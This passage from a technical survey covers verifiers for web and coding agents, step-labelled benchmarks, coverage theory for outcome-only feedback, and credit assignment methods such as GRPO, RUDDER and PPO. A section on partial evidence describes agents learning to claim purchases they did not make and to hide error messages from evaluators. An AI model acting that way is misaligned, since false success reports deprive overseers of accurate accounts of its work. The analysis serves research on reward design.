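Even a complete set of screenshots contains only the pages the agent opened. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the highest-ranked ice hockey team in a conference with two divisions but checked only one. The verifier can recognise this failure only with outside knowledge that the other division exists. Their rules penalise an agent for missing something commonly known to exist, but accept a conclusion such as "no online booking available" when none of the pages suggests otherwise.

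### Agreement with human judges

Rosset and colleagues compared the three verifiers' judgments with labels from their own experts on 140 trajectories. The table gives the results for outcomes. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A false positive is a failed attempt that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a successful one that it rejects.

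| Verifier | Language model | Kappa | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed attempt, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. Giving the older verifiers the same language model made them stricter, but their agreement was still lower than the Universal Verifier's. Rosset and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to how the Universal Verifier selects screenshots. The comparison can't establish this, because the verifiers also differ in their rubrics and scoring stages.

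A second test used 106 trajectories and outside annotators, who judged each one before and after reading the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. On outcomes, kappa between the verifier and the annotators rose from 0.39 before they read these to 0.63 afterwards, while kappa between pairs of annotators went from 0.57 to 0.53. The verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that the annotators had counted as successful before reading its reasoning. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. This holds for process scores even before people read its reasoning, but for outcomes only afterwards.

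Annotators changed about 17% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. Some of their comments suggest that the verifier had found real mistakes. One annotator had initially accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded plausible, although none of the screenshots showed them. The same annotator had missed a cheaper car that was visible in a search result.

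Other benchmarks have similar problems with human labels. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trajectories with expert labels. In the benchmark's paper, no language-model judge exceeded 70% precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 trajectories that the benchmark labelled as successes, and the expert rejected 8. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so some of these disagreements may reflect different standards.

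### Fitting a long trajectory into the input

A trajectory can contain hundreds of screenshots, more than many models can process at once. Keeping only the last few reduces computation, but it would remove the magazine page that reveals the mistake in attempt C. Selecting screenshots by relevance can keep that page, as long as the verifier identifies it as relevant.

Wan and colleagues' system, SeekJudge, summarises the trajectory instead. One component describes how the screen changed at each step and another identifies what the agent clicked on, which together produce a text timeline. A third component reads the timeline and, when it needs a detail, calls a fourth to examine one screenshot. It can do this up to eight times before giving its verdict. No component receives more than two images at once, and the largest input is a quarter to a sixth of the size that earlier judges need. Any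 such summary may leave out the detail that would have prompted a closer look. If the timeline records only that the agent "opened a face wash page", for example, the third component may not call for a check of the brand.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents on SeekJudge's scores and compared them with agents trained on a benchmark's own checking programs. The checking programs measured success for both groups. Across six combinations of agent and application, the SeekJudge-trained agents succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on new tasks, with a standard error of 1.15 points, while the agents trained on the checking programs did better on the training tasks.

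In software work, a summary can easily lose a file name or the exact wording of an error. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore keep important earlier steps word for word, with their step numbers, alongside the most recent steps. They use this method for the coding agent's input, but a verifier that reads a summary faces the same problem. They don't compare the method with summarizing.

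Wang and colleagues tried three ways of dividing up the judging. They first asked a language model about every combination of step and subgoal, which could take thousands of calls. They then had the model judge the steps in order, telling it which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. Finally, they put the whole trajectory into a single request, which could reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it without errors.

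### Experiments that change the evidence

Few studies change the evidence while keeping everything else the same. The clearest test comes from Wan and colleagues, who always included the screenshot that settled the verdict and varied how many other images accompanied it. Accuracy fell as they added more screenshots from the same trajectory, but not when they added random-noise images that took up the same amount of input. Input length therefore doesn't explain the loss. The more likely explanation is that the other screenshots contained plausible but irrelevant evidence that competed with the decisive screenshot.

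*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing a trajectory before judging its steps. The paper's method groups consecutive steps that serve the same subgoal, such as "find the product" or "check out". The verifier judges each step using the later steps in its group, because a click that looks pointless at first may turn out to be useful. The table shows the share of human step labels that each version matched.

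| Evidence for each step | All steps | Good steps | Bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps grouped by subgoal | 81.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| Whole trajectory as one group | 75.4% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.4% | 97.3% | 47.0% |

When the verifier saw the whole trajectory or a fixed window, it accepted nearly every good step but also half or more of the bad ones. Grouping steps by subgoal made it better at finding mistakes but somewhat more likely to reject good steps. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the evidence shown, because grouping also gives the verifier a more specific goal to judge each step against.

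### Benchmarks with step labels

*CUARewardBench* (Shang et al., 2025) contains 272 trajectories, each with fewer than 25 steps and a human label for success. People also labelled 346 key steps as good or bad, where a good step makes success more likely. Some bad steps come from successful attempts, and some good steps come from failed ones. In a sample of 53 errors by language-model judges, 36% were reasoning errors and 30% were failures to understand the image. Verdicts were much more reliable when they were accepted only if several prompts and models agreed. Under that rule, 90% of the positive verdicts and 93% of the negative verdicts on whole trajectories were right.

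Wan and colleagues' own benchmark, CUAStepBench, has human labels for all 5,634 steps, about 500 of which are errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of relevant cases that the verifier found.

| Verifier | F1 for whole trajectories | F1 for finding bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82.2 | Not reported |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 77.9 | Not reported |
| SeekJudge with large models | 74.9 | 45.7 |
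| SeekJudge with a 9-billion-parameter model | 74.2 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 37.9 |

The verifiers came fairly close to the human expert on whole trajectories but were poor at finding the steps that went wrong. The benchmark was made deliberately hard by keeping tasks on which SeekJudge was unsure of the outcome, so these scores would probably be higher on ordinary trajectories. Shang and colleagues' grouping method scored 40.1 at finding bad steps, compared with 36.3 for SeekJudge using the same language model. It found 57% of the errors, compared with 31% for SeekJudge, but a smaller share of the steps it flagged were real errors.

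OSWorld-Pro has the most detailed labels. It covers 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The annotation took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels. The table compares the best language-model judge with human reviewers, using F1 averaged over the possible answers.

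| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was good at recognising completed work but poor at recognising when success was impossible. It called the subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while people did so in 15.3%. More reasoning lowered its score on this question, from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at the highest setting.

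It is hard to judge whether a task was possible because the answer depends on actions the agent didn't take. For example, a menu option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. Skalse and Abate's instruction to always keep a way back open raises the same difficulty. This matters for the Universal Verifier's separate process score, which is fair only if the verifier can distinguish an impossible task from one the agent gave up on too soon.

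### Rubric scores for coding agents

A coding agent's work is easier to check than a shopping agent's because developers can often test the result by running the software. But Han and colleagues note that a faulty repair can pass incomplete tests. Test results also don't distinguish a direct solution from one that took many unnecessary steps.

Their system, SWE-TRACE, therefore adds a rubric score for the completed trajectory. A language model writes a rubric for each software problem, covering which files the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless tests, and how many steps it should need. A reward model gives the trajectory a score s between 0 and 1, which the training reward combines with the test result:

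reward = (1 − γ) × s if the tests fail

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s if the tests pass

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1, so every success earns more than every failure, and the rubric score determines the ranking within each group. For example, if γ is 0.7, a well-organised failure with a rubric score of 0.9 earns 0.27, while a messy success with a rubric score of 0.2 earns 0.76.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on tests, starting from the same trained model. They evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

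| Model | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 36.2% solved | 38.9% solved |
| 30 billion parameters | 61.1% solved | 63.5% solved |

The agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% fewer tokens per problem. For the larger model, the improvement was 12 more problems solved. A rubric that names the expected files could mark down a valid repair made in other files, much like the unstated requirements in Rosset and colleagues' early rubrics. The formula limits this penalty, because a repair that passes the tests still earns at least γ.

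### Why partial evidence rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the people who judge trajectories observe only part of what happened. They assume that an evaluator considers what might have produced the evidence and averages the returns of those possibilities:

apparent return = Σ P(τ | o) × G(τ)

The evidence is o, the true return of trajectory τ is G(τ), and P(τ | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to τ after seeing o. A policy trained on these judgements learns to maximise the apparent return.

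In the shopping task, suppose a purchase is worth 1 and no purchase is worth 0. The evaluator reads only the final message and estimates that 90% of messages reporting an order are true, so it scores attempt B 0.9 and attempt A 0. An agent at the login page can't complete the purchase, but it can raise its score from 0 to 0.9 by claiming that it did. The evaluator's estimate may have been accurate at first, but training on these scores makes false reports more common.

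Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest apparent return is not truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes evaluators overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. The other is overjustification, in which it gives up some true return to stop evaluators from underestimating it. In their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. Hiding error messages is deceptive inflation, and producing an unnecessarily detailed log to reassure the evaluator is overjustification. Neither requires an intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

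A developer who knows exactly what evaluators observed and how they interpreted it can sometimes work out the true return from their judgements. In other cases, several rewards fit the same judgements, and the developer can't tell which is right by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

Rosset and colleagues' experiment shows that giving evaluators more evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. The annotators had access to the agents' trajectories but still accepted some reports that the screenshots did not support. A verifier that checks every claim against the screenshots is less likely to reward false reports. But the agent decides which pages to open, so training could still favour agents that avoid pages likely to contradict their answers.

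### How irrelevant evidence can mislead

More evidence also gives a reward model more opportunities to learn the wrong pattern. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on comparisons between trajectories. Some of the models predicted preferences on test data almost perfectly but produced poor policies. These models had learned features that accompanied good behaviour in the training data but weren't why people preferred it. The policies optimised for those features in situations the training data didn't cover, and scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one.

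A shopping verifier could make the same mistake. If most of the successful purchases in its training data came from a shop with an orange page header, the verifier might learn to reward orange headers. Its test accuracy would stay high as long as the test data came from the same shops. An agent trained on its scores could then earn reward for visiting the shop without buying anything.

This differs from the effect that Wan and colleagues measured by adding screenshots. In their test, the extra images interfered with a single judgement, whereas the robot reward models had learned a false association during training. Selecting relevant screenshots reduces the interference, but it helps with a false association only if it leaves out the misleading feature, and an orange header would appear on the pages the verifier needs. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*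 offers another approach. It adds written reasons to comparisons, which can indicate which features mattered to the person judging.

Tien and colleagues found that hiding relevant parts of the state made reward models more likely to learn the wrong features. For instance, a verifier that checks whether an agent made a purchase, but never receives the order page, has to rely on other signs that tend to accompany one, such as a confident final message.

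## How much data trajectory-level feedback requires

Even a reward model that receives all the relevant evidence has to learn from a limited number of labels. An outcome label gives one number or one choice per trajectory, while labelling each step of a 20-step trajectory gives 20. The number of extra trajectories needed to make up for this depends on the reward and on how the recorded behaviour was produced. Some cases need only modestly more data, but in others no amount is enough.

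### One score per episode

If the return is a per-step sum, each labelled trajectory supplies one equation. Suppose a robot visits room A three times and room B once, and its attempt scores 7. In another attempt it visits A once and B twice, and scores 4:

3 × r(A) + r(B) = 7

r(A) + 2 × r(B) = 4

Only r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1 satisfy both equations, so two outcome labels determine the reward for each room. If every attempt visited the two rooms equally often, the learner could work out only the sum r(A) + r(B), however many attempts it saw.

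*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2021) and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) study learners that get a single score at the end of each attempt. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes this early theory as relying on well-structured rewards, mostly linear ones. A linear reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as the visit counts in the example. Later work studies more general reward models, for which the amount of data needed depends on coverage.

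### Two measures of coverage

Much of the theory concerns offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. It wants to know the value of a target policy, usually the best one, which may behave differently from the policy that produced the data. Two ratios measure how well the data cover the target:

per-step coverage ratio = the largest value, over all steps t, states s and actions a, of P_target(s_t = s, a_t = a) / P_data(s_t = s, a_t = a)

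per-trajectory coverage ratio = the largest value, over all trajectories τ, of P_target(τ) / P_data(τ)

Researchers call these ratios concentrability coefficients. A high ratio means poor coverage, and the ratio is infinite if the target does something that never occurs in the data.

Consider a task with one state and two actions, left and right. The data come from a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step, and the target always goes left. At each step the target goes left with probability 1 and the data policy with probability 1/2, so the per-step ratio is 2. The data policy goes left at all H steps with probability 1/2^H, so the per-trajectory ratio is 2^H:

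| Steps | Per-step ratio | Per-trajectory ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

Among 1,000 recordings of 20 steps each, about 500 go left at any given step, but the chance that at least one goes left at all 20 steps is about 0.1%.

With step labels, those 500 examples are enough to estimate the reward for going left at each step. They may be useless with outcome labels if the reward is unrestricted. Zhan and colleagues prove this with a reward that adds a small bonus or penalty only if every action matches the target's. The learner has to see that exact trajectory to find out which it is. For a per-trajectory ratio C and a large number N of labelled comparisons, the learner's worst-case shortfall is at least of the order of √((C − 1)/N). A ratio of 2^20 therefore requires about a million times as many comparisons as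 a ratio of 2.

That result applies to the least restricted form of trajectory score. Many designers instead assume that the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards, and for this case two published theorems seem to contradict each other.

### A case where no amount of data is enough

Zhan and colleagues also prove that good per-step coverage is not enough, even if the true reward is a sum. In the simplest version of their example, the agent makes two moves in a single state. Either left earns 1 each time and right earns 0, or the reverse, and the learner has to find out which.

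| Trajectory | Share of the data | Return if left pays | Return if right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the per-step ratio is only 2. But every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 in both cases. A person comparing two of them would choose at random, and a person scoring them would give each a 1, so neither kind of label distinguishes the cases. Any policy's returns in the two cases add up to 2, so in at least one case its return is at least 1 below the best possible return of 2. A single trajectory with step labels would be enough to tell the cases apart.

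The theorem holds for every horizon of two or more steps and every per-step ratio above 1. For ratios of 2 or more, the worst-case shortfall stays above a fixed amount no matter how many comparisons the learner receives.

### A theorem that points the other way

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that per-step coverage is sufficient, at a cost that grows only polynomially with the horizon. The learner fits step rewards to the outcome labels by squared error, as Ren and Xie do, then uses them to fill in the missing step labels and runs an ordinary offline algorithm. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

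H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here C is the per-step ratio for that policy, N is the number of labelled trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a given accuracy, the number of trajectories this guarantee requires grows with H³ × C instead of with the per-trajectory ratio.

The coin-toss task shows why this is possible. To compare going left with going right at step 7, the learner can take the average return of the trajectories that went left at that step and subtract the average for those that went right. Because the coin also decides the other 19 steps, they contribute equally on average to both groups, so the difference is r_7(left) − r_7(right). By combining such differences, the learner can work out the return of the all-left trajectory without seeing it.

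A short calculation gives the exact cost in this task. Let m be the fitted model's average error on the return of a recorded trajectory, and let e_t be half the difference between its errors for left and right at step t. Then:

average squared error in the data = m² + e_1² + … + e_20²

error on the all-left trajectory = m + e_1 + … + e_20

The square of a sum of 21 numbers is at most 21 times the sum of their squares. Moving from the data to the target therefore multiplies the squared error by at most 21. Without the assumption that the reward is a sum, the factor could be 2^20.

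### The change-of-measure lemma

In most environments one action affects which states come next, so the learner can't treat the steps as independent coin tosses. Jia and colleagues handle this with a lemma that carries a bound on the total error from the recorded trajectories to those of another policy. The difficulty is that errors can cancel out. A model might overrate an early step by 5 and underrate a later one by 5, which fits the recordings perfectly but fails for a policy that takes only the first of these steps. The proof rules this out in four stages:

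1. Take a state that the data visit often. A Markov policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, so what it does next doesn't depend on how it arrived. If the error accumulated on the way there varied from one route to another, the same continuations would follow every route, and they could not cancel all the different errors. Since the total error is small in the data, the error accumulated by the time the agent reaches state s must be close to a fixed number, b(s).
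2. A step from s to the next state s′ must then have an error close to b(s′) − b(s).
3. Along any path through such states, these differences cancel in sequence and leave a total close to zero, even if the data never contain that path.
4. States without this property are rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most C times as often. Adding this risk over the horizon multiplies it by about H × C, whereas multiplying the ratios step by step would give C^H.

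The lemma bounds the target's average squared error by the average squared error in the data multiplied by H³ × C and a constant. The constant in the proof is 7,425, so the bound is weak for short tasks. With a per-step ratio of 2, the lemma's overall factor is smaller than the per-trajectory ratio only for tasks of 29 steps or more. At 100 steps, it is about 1.5 × 10^10, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for the per-trajectory ratio. The true factor can be far lower than either, as in the coin-toss task, where it is 21.

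The theorem guarantees accurate values for whole policies, but not accurate rewards for single steps. In the coin-toss task, a model could add 1 to both rewards at step 3 and subtract 1 from both at step 8. It would still fit every label as well as before and rank every policy in the same order.

### The source of the apparent conflict

Zhan and colleagues' theorem allows the recorded trajectories to come from any distribution. But Jia and colleagues' theorem assumes that a Markov policy produced them, and the first stage of its proof depends on this assumption.

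| Property | Zhan and colleagues' two-step example | Jia and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| True reward is a per-step sum | Yes | Required |
| Low per-step ratio | Yes, 2 for every policy | Required |
| Type of label | Comparisons, though scores fail too | Scores or comparisons |
| Data come from a Markov policy | No | Required |

No Markov policy could have produced the data in the two-step example. Since there is only one state, an agent that always follows left with right and right with left has to remember its first move. A Markov policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes right at each step would also go left twice in some attempts. If it chose each direction with equal probability, a quarter of the attempts would be "left, left", and we could tell from their return of 2 or 0 which action is rewarded.

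Real datasets can easily break this assumption. Suppose one demonstrator always goes left then right, and another always goes right then left. Each follows a Markov policy, but pooling their recordings produces the data in the example. Selecting trajectories by their outcomes, as Early and colleagues did to balance their training sets, can also create a dependence between earlier and later actions that the state doesn't explain.

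Adding the previous move to the state makes the pooled data Markov again, but it doesn't solve the problem. The data never contain a move to the left from the new state "has just gone left", so the per-step ratio for the all-left policy becomes infinite. The theorem of Jia and colleagues therefore gives no guarantee, which is consistent with the example.

### When the state contains the whole text

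Language models are an extreme case of this, because their state usually contains all the text so far. Every policy is then Markov, but the last state and action contain the complete trajectory, so the per-step ratio at the last step equals the per-trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement essentially disappears in this setting. They expect larger benefits in areas such as robotics, where states can be compact.

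A simplified version of the key task shows how much the choice of memory matters. At each of 20 steps, the agent visits either the key zone or the treasure zone. The data policy chooses by coin toss, while the target policy visits the key zone first and the treasure zone at every later step. If the state includes one bit for whether the agent has the key, the highest per-step ratio is 4. This occurs at step 2, when the agent has the key and chooses the treasure zone in a quarter of the recorded attempts. If the state includes the full history, the highest ratio is 2^20. Without memory, it is 2, but the reward is no longer a per-step sum, so the theorem doesn't apply.

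These ratios describe the worst case for a learner that may treat every trajectory separately. A real reward model applies what it learns from one trajectory to similar ones. Zhan and colleagues therefore base their positive result on a finer measure, which depends on the set of candidate reward models. It is the largest error a candidate can have on the target, relative to its typical error on the data. For comparisons in the 20-step coin-toss task, the square of this measure is only 10 if every candidate is a per-step sum. The theory doesn't give a value for a neural network that scores text.

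Their algorithm also works when the data cover only some policies. It keeps every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then scores each policy by its value under the model least favourable to it, relative to a reference such as the average recorded trajectory, and chooses the policy with the highest score. A policy that relies on poorly covered behaviour does badly under at least one of these models, so the data need to cover only the target policy, not every policy the learner might consider. Jia and colleagues show that a similar form of caution weakens the coverage requirement in their result in the same way.

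### The extra cost of comparisons

Comparisons give less information than scores, especially when one trajectory is much better than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted preference barely changes once the difference in returns is large. The last column of this table shows how much the difference would have to change, per unit of change in the predicted probability:

| Difference in returns | Chance of preferring the better one | Sensitivity factor |
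|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

A reward model that predicts a difference in return of 12 when the truth is 10 gives almost the same probabilities for people's choices as a correct model, so those choices rarely reveal the error. The number of comparisons in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee grows with the square of this factor, taken at the largest possible difference. Jia and colleagues' corresponding theorem also includes a factor that is exponential in the range of returns. If each step can add a fixed amount to the return, both guarantees become exponential in the horizon, even with perfect coverage.

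Zhan and colleagues find that comparing two actions in the same state can avoid this data requirement, provided people judge the actions by their long-term value. The relevant range is then how much a single action changes that value, which can stay small in a long task. These comparisons also need only per-step coverage, but they are harder for people to make.

### Learners that collect their own data

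An online learner can try new behaviour and request labels for it, so it isn't limited to the coverage of a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues measure the difficulty of an environment by its coverability, which is the lowest per-step ratio that a single data distribution could achieve against all the policies under consideration. The coin-toss task has a coverability of 2.

Their algorithm learns from one score per attempt. If coverability is C, the reward and value models have about d adjustable parameters, and the policy may fall short of the best by ε, the number of attempts it needs is roughly

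C × d × H³ / ε²

This number is only about H times the one in a comparable guarantee for step rewards. The result assumes that the models can represent the true rewards and values, and certain intermediate quantities in the calculation. A version for comparisons has a similar guarantee.

The algorithm chooses rewards and values together, favouring combinations that fit the labels and predict a high return. It collects data by following the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each h from 1 to H. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler approach, which fits a reward model first and then uses its predictions to explore, can fail completely. An early error in the reward model can keep the agent in a region where new attempts provide no useful information, so the model never improves.

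The same paper proves that some other tasks require exponentially more attempts with outcome labels than with step rewards. These tasks have only two steps, and the learner already knows how actions change the state. The reward at each step is a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of d features. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d²/ε². With outcome labels alone, it grows exponentially with d for any algorithm that comes within 0.1 of the best return at least three quarters of the time.

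The proof shows that the second problem is as hard as searching for a hidden direction in d-dimensional space when almost every choice gives the same reward. The two results are compatible because the favourable one depends on coverability, which can be enormous when there are many directions to try. Step rewards let a learner use the simple formula behind the reward instead of searching. The problem has only two steps, so the length of the trajectory can't be the cause of the difficulty.

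### How the signal from early steps fades

Long trajectories create a separate problem if the only feedback is whether the finished attempt succeeded. Emadi analyses processes in which each step makes the effects of earlier steps harder to detect. For example, suppose each stage of production has a 4% chance of making a good item faulty or a faulty item good. After many stages, an item that was faulty early on is almost as likely to pass the final test as one that was good.

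The contraction rate, η, is an upper limit on how much of the statistical difference between two situations survives one step. In the example it is (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85. Suppose a learner wants to distinguish a good step from a bad one that lies k steps before the end. If the two initially differ by an amount Δ², the number of final results it needs is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

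where ε is the accepted total error rate, which the approximate figures below ignore. Solving for k gives the critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which n results could be enough:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's worked example uses illustrative values for a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. The critical horizon is ln(2,000) / ln(1/0.85), or about 47 steps, so the final test alone can't identify faults in the earliest stages. If η were 0.90, the horizon would be 72 steps and the final test could be enough.

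The limit is gradual, as the minimum number of wafers for different distances shows:

| Steps until the next test | Minimum number of wafers |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 290 |
| 50 | about 17,000 |
| 100 | about 57 million |

A single inspection halfway through the 50-stage process therefore reduces the minimum number of wafers from about 17,000 to 290. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every step blurs the signal equally, and that inspections should otherwise be closer together where the signal blurs most. For language models, this suggests labelling the reasoning at intervals instead of at every step.

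Several attempts from the same starting point are worth less than the same number of independent attempts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their results is ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent attempts. In Emadi's test on grade-school maths problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and the benefit levelled off at the equivalent of 2.2 independent attempts.

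The critical horizon depends strongly on η, which is hard to know in advance. Suppose faults are permanent and each stage has a 1% chance of introducing one. Then η is 0.99, and the critical horizon for the 10,000 wafers in the example could be about 756 steps, because a pass at the end shows that every earlier stage went well.

The bound also applies only to methods that rely on the final results alone. A learner that observes the item's condition along the way can estimate how each stage changes it and how the last condition affects the test, then combine the two estimates. A weak signal can also mean that the stage matters little. With a 4% chance of change per stage, an item's condition 50 stages before the end alters its chance of passing by only about 1.5 percentage points.

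Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to the coverage ratio, which grows exponentially with the number of steps in these long processes.

### When trajectory labels cost little or much

| Condition | Lower cost | Higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | A per-step sum, given the state | Depends on the whole trajectory in an arbitrary way |
| State | Compact but complete | Full history, or missing relevant facts |
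| Source of the data | One policy that uses only the state and varies its actions | Pooled or filtered attempts whose actions always occur in the same combinations |
| Labels | Scores, or comparisons of similar trajectories | Comparisons with very large differences in return |
| Effect of early steps | Still visible in the result | Blurred by many later steps |

Robot tasks with a compact state are often closer to the middle column, while long pieces of reasoning by a language model are often closer to the last. Developers can change some of these conditions when they collect the data. If the recorded policy makes some random choices at each step, independently of its earlier choices, actions that would otherwise always occur together will sometimes occur separately. Outcome labels can then show what each action contributes.

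## Turning one trajectory score into feedback for each action

When a trajectory receives only one score, the training method must determine which actions to reinforce. The simplest approach gives every action the final score. This works on average, but each action's feedback also includes the effects of all the other actions.

The 20-step coin-toss task shows how noisy this feedback can be. Suppose each left move earns 1 point and each right move earns nothing. Comparing the average score of attempts that went left at step 7 with that of attempts that went right gives the true difference of 1 in expectation, but the other 19 steps make the scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The learner needs about 1,900 attempts to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.1. With a separate reward for each step, it needs only one example of each move.

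### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Every step of an attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts at the key task score 1 if the agent reaches the treasure with the key and 0 otherwise:

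| Attempt | Score | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key and reaches the treasure | 1 | +1.73 |
| Fetches the key, then wanders away | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fetches the key, then runs out of time | 0 | −0.58 |
| Goes straight to the treasure | 0 | −0.58 |

Fetching the key was the right move in all three attempts that included it, but GRPO penalises it in two of them. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO can also reinforce useless actions in successful attempts. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

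Better feedback for each action doesn't help if the policy lacks the information it needs to choose. In the key task, a policy that receives only its position has to use the same action probabilities at each position whether or not it has the key, so feedback from different attempts pushes those probabilities in opposite directions. A history-dependent reward may therefore need a policy that remembers the history. Language-model agents often have this memory because their input includes the earlier turns. For example, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at each turn as the whole interaction so far.

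### Equal shares and fitted rewards

One method divides a trajectory's score equally among its H steps. The shares add up to the score, but a wasted step gets the same share as a decisive one.

Another way to get feedback for each action is to fit step rewards that add up to the trajectory's score, as Jia and colleagues do. With varied enough data, this can separate useful steps from wasted ones, although several sets of step rewards may fit the scores equally well.

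### Differences between successive predictions

A third approach predicts the final score after each step and credits the step with the change in the prediction. RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, divides returns in this way. In the key task, it might work as follows:

| Moment | Predicted final score | Credit for the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | None |
| After wandering | 0.2 | 0 |
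| After fetching the key | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After reaching the treasure | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the credit goes to fetching the key, even though the agent receives its reward at the treasure. The credits add up to 0.8. The other 0.2 is the score the model predicted before the agent acted, and a method that must preserve the full return can add it to the first step.

If another agent fetches the key but then runs out of time, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0. Fetching the key still gets 0.7, and what the agent did afterwards gets −0.9. GRPO would penalise fetching the key as much as what the agent did afterwards.

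These credits are only as good as the predictions, and training on final scores alone may leave the earlier predictions unconstrained, as in some recurrent reward models. The same concern applies to R3HF, a method for language models that takes the differences between a reward model's scores for successive partial responses. Such methods assume that a model trained on whole responses can also judge partial ones, an assumption that *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes as largely heuristic.

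Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, trains a separate network called a critic to predict future reward. It usually combines changes in the critic's predictions over several steps:

A_t = δ_t + λ × A_{t+1}

Here δ_t is the change in the prediction at step t, with the actual score taking the place of the last prediction. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later changes count. For the successful attempt, it has this effect:

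| λ | Wandering | Fetching the key | Reaching the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With λ = 0, each action's credit depends entirely on the critic's accuracy. With λ = 1, the credit is the final score minus the critic's prediction just before the action, so it includes the effects of later actions, and wandering gets as much credit as fetching the key.

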